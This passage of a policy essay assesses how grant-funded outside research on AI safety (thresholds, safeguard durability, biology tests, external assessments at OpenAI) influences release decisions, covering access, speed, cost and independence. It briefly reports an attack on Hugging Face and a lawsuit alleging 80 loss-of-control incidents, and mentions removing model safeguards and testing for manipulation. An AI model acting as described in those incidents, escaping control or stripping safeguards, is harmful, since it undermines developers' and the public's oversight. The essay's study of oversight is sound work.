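Access also has to last long enough to be useful. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

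The claim that outsiders can work without full access is true of some tools. Outsiders can write a framework for thresholds, criticise a published defence or test a public model. But they can't do much about training or internal use unless a company gives them access.

### Tracing what happened to the work

"Uptake" can mean that another researcher cites a piece of work, that a developer or government uses it in a test or writes it into a rule, or that it is decisive, meaning a company would have made a different release decision without it. The table shows the furthest use that can be traced for each of several outside projects.

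| Work | Connection to a grant | Furthest use traced |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues on durable safeguards | One senior author acknowledges support from CSET's Foundational Research Grants (FRG) | Cited |
| The Berkeley thresholds for intolerable risk | The report acknowledges FRG's support | None |
| Partnership on AI's framework for monitoring agents | CSET provided seed funding | None |
| Liang and Ho's work on access for audits | FRG grantees | None |
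| FAR.AI's manipulation test | Founders Pledge is paying for FAR.AI's next tests | Led Google to build its own tests |
| EvalEval's data format for test results | Founders Pledge is paying for a dashboard that uses it | Adopted by CAISI |
| SecureBio's biology tests | The AI Safety Fund later announced a grant to SecureBio for another project | Used in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss |
| METR's idea of a frontier safety policy | None traced | Companies' own policies, with similar requirements in California law |

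"None" means no use is known. A thorough search of system cards, the European Union's code and government guidance might find some. CSET lists its grantees and their subjects but not their publications or who has used them, which makes such a search harder.

The citations of Qi and colleagues' paper are weak evidence that it influenced release decisions. Wallace and colleagues cite it twice, both times alongside other papers, for the general point that people can remove a model's safeguards. They assume this in their study, but the attack they ran was OpenAI's own. O'Brien and colleagues also cite the paper, which shows that it reached other researchers in the field.

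Wallace and colleagues drew on other outside work much more directly, using biology questions and hacking problems that academics had published and running four of SecureBio's tests with SecureBio itself. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. This is the clearest case here of outside tools contributing to a release, but it doesn't show that any one of them was decisive. OpenAI's internal tests supported the same conclusion as SecureBio's, so the company might well have published the weights without SecureBio's tests.

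The two successes that Founders Pledge reports, Google's change to Gemini and CAISI's adoption of the data format, both came before the grants it describes. They are good evidence that Founders Pledge chose capable teams, but not that its money caused either success.

Ideas have had more influence than particular tools. METR says it introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and that the first company piloted one that September. By the end of 2025, twenty companies had promised to write one, and California law required something similar of large developers. METR is describing its own influence, but the dates support its account. Safety cases may be another example, since CSET suggested them in its call two years before OpenAI introduced them. But the idea came from other industries, and several groups had adapted it for AI, so nobody can say how much credit any funder deserves.

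No funded tool in the table is known to have been decisive in a release decision. OpenAI does report, in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, that results from outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the American and British AI institutes, inform its reviews of models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these assessments as confirming the company's safety claims or providing additional evidence for them, but a result can do either without changing a release decision.

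The outside finding that most visibly affected access to a model in 2026 came from a report by Amazon researchers, which led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. No grant funded the work. Officials could understand the finding quickly and had the power to act on it.

### Speed

In April 2025, OpenAI listed six systems for which it had published safety findings. The earliest, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024 and the latest, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, so OpenAI released a new system about every eight weeks. At that rate, it would release about 13 systems before a team with a 24-month grant finished its work.

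Some grants are longer still. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* (2025) describes a three-year award of $499,597 made in June 2025. The project builds on a method that finds features of text that predict some outcome and describes them in plain language as hypotheses for researchers to test. If the work runs its full term, the models available at the start will be out of date by the end.

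Funders can reply that a concept stays useful longer than any one model. The Berkeley project's method could work on models that don't exist yet, and Qi and colleagues' advice to run an attack several times is as good now as it was in 2024. METR's idea of a frontier safety policy dates from 2023 and has lasted through several generations of models.

This reply is mostly right, but concepts need revision too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI kept the idea of a threshold, but when a model was about to cross one, it found that it needed new rules for what happens after that. A team that had worked on that question since 2024 could have been very useful to OpenAI if someone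 there knew about the work.

### Scale

The $750,000 grant ceiling is large for a university project but small for a frontier developer. ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers each spend around $600 a day on AI model usage, and that some spend more than $7,000. At $600 a day, the full grant would cover five researchers' usage for 250 working days, with nothing left for salaries. At $7,000 a day, it would cover one researcher's usage for 107 days.

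Even with OpenAI's training software and data, an FRG grantee also couldn't match the million-dollar computing budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for their attacker.

Outsiders therefore shouldn't try to compete with developers at building large tests. Checking a claim often costs much less than producing it. Qi and colleagues, for example, mainly had to rerun other people's attacks with different random seeds. Agreeing on a format can be cheap too. The dashboard that uses EvalEval's format is costing Founders Pledge $63,000, less than a tenth of FRG's ceiling. But a developer, a government or several funders together would have to pay for a human uplift trial or a worst-case attack on a frontier model.

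### Independence

Developers help finance the AI Safety Fund and run it through their industry association. Philanthropic funders such as CSET are freer to support critics, but they can't offer access to unreleased models. Governments can offer both money and access, but they have their own aims. DARPA wants AI Forge to help secure "American AI dominance" and plans to use the results in military systems. AI Forge would therefore be a poor fit for research on whether a model that the armed forces want should stay unreleased.

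In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that show what a developer may ask for in return for access. These are contracts for assessments, not research grants, but a grantee who needed the same access would probably face similar terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes many of the terms. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

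Mother Jones argues that this is not independence, because OpenAI can withhold information for reasons such as security and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other critics have made similar points. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, although Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

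The terms are better than the harshest criticism suggests, because Apollo can publish bad news and explain what it was unable to check, which many consultants could not do. But an assessor can't report that a document is missing if it never knew the document existed. Staff conversations and internal messages would help most with this problem. thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

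The more access a developer gives researchers, the less independent of it they tend to be, and a funder can do only a little about this. It could pay the researchers itself, so that a developer unhappy with their findings can't cut off their income. It could also refuse to fund any project whose agreement lets the developer remove findings because they are unfavourable.

### Incentives

A company that wants to release a model can ignore a good tool. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, allows the company's leadership to reject recommendations from its own safety advisers, so leadership can also reject advice from an outside grantee at Princeton.

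The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause and to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. The Berkeley researchers had already proposed numerical limits in early 2025, with support from FRG. Anthropic may have good reasons not to use those limits, since some of them are poorly designed, but a lack of proposals does not explain why a company adopts no numerical limit at all. A law requiring numerical thresholds would probably do more than additional grants for threshold frameworks.

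Rules can change what a company writes down. The Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion, but the separate document that OpenAI wrote to fit California's law and the European code does cover "harmful manipulation", probably because the code covers it. This does not show whether the rules also changed how OpenAI tests its models.

Companies are not the only users of release tools, which is the best reply to the objection about incentives. ITPro reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents involving a loss of control. A court may have to decide what a careful developer would have done, and it could compare OpenAI's conduct with published methods. Auditors will also need such methods, and OpenAI itself supports two California bills that would increase demand for them, one on independent safety assessments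 and one on standards for AI auditors.

Publicity can also change a company's incentives without any law, as it may have done with Gemini. This works best when a test produces a result the public can understand, such as a model persuading people to support mass violence. A finding that a safeguard fails in two runs out of five is just as important for an open-weight release but much less likely to embarrass the company.

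### What a funder could do differently

Funders can spare each grantee months of negotiation by securing access to models before inviting applications, as Thinking Machines and DARPA do. DARPA's arrangement is more promising for release tools because several companies take part, so a team might be able to test its method on more than one developer's model. It is too early to know whether either programme will influence a release.

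Funders could also make awards faster, as Thinking Machines does. Quick awards make sense for testing a new model or checking a company's claim, where a useful answer may take only weeks. They are less important for a framework that will take two years to develop. A funder could keep a small fund that staff can spend within days of a major release and a larger one for slower work.

Maintenance is harder to fund because it rarely produces a new paper. If CSET held back a fifth of a $750,000 award until the project ended, a team would have $50,000 a year for three years to replace leaked questions, fix software and answer developers who want to use the tool. CSET has already funded similar work outside AI models, on better systems for reporting security incidents at the Python Package Index.

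The most useful change might be for funders to find a user before the work starts, as Founders Pledge did with the EU's AI Office. A developer could also be that user, by signing a short agreement to run the finished tool on its next frontier model before deciding on release, publish the result, and state whether the result affected the decision. It would not have to follow the result. Developers would prefer to sign up for tools that are unlikely to embarrass them, so a funder shouldn't make such an agreement a condition of every grant. But even a few agreements would provide evidence about release decisions that is almost entirely missing now.

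Transluce may provide some of this evidence sooner. According to thezvi, it will first spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that the second assessment would cover how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for the public. The terms of the first assessment bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the same terms apply in 2027, the public may learn how tests affected the models OpenAI released, but not the ones it kept internal.
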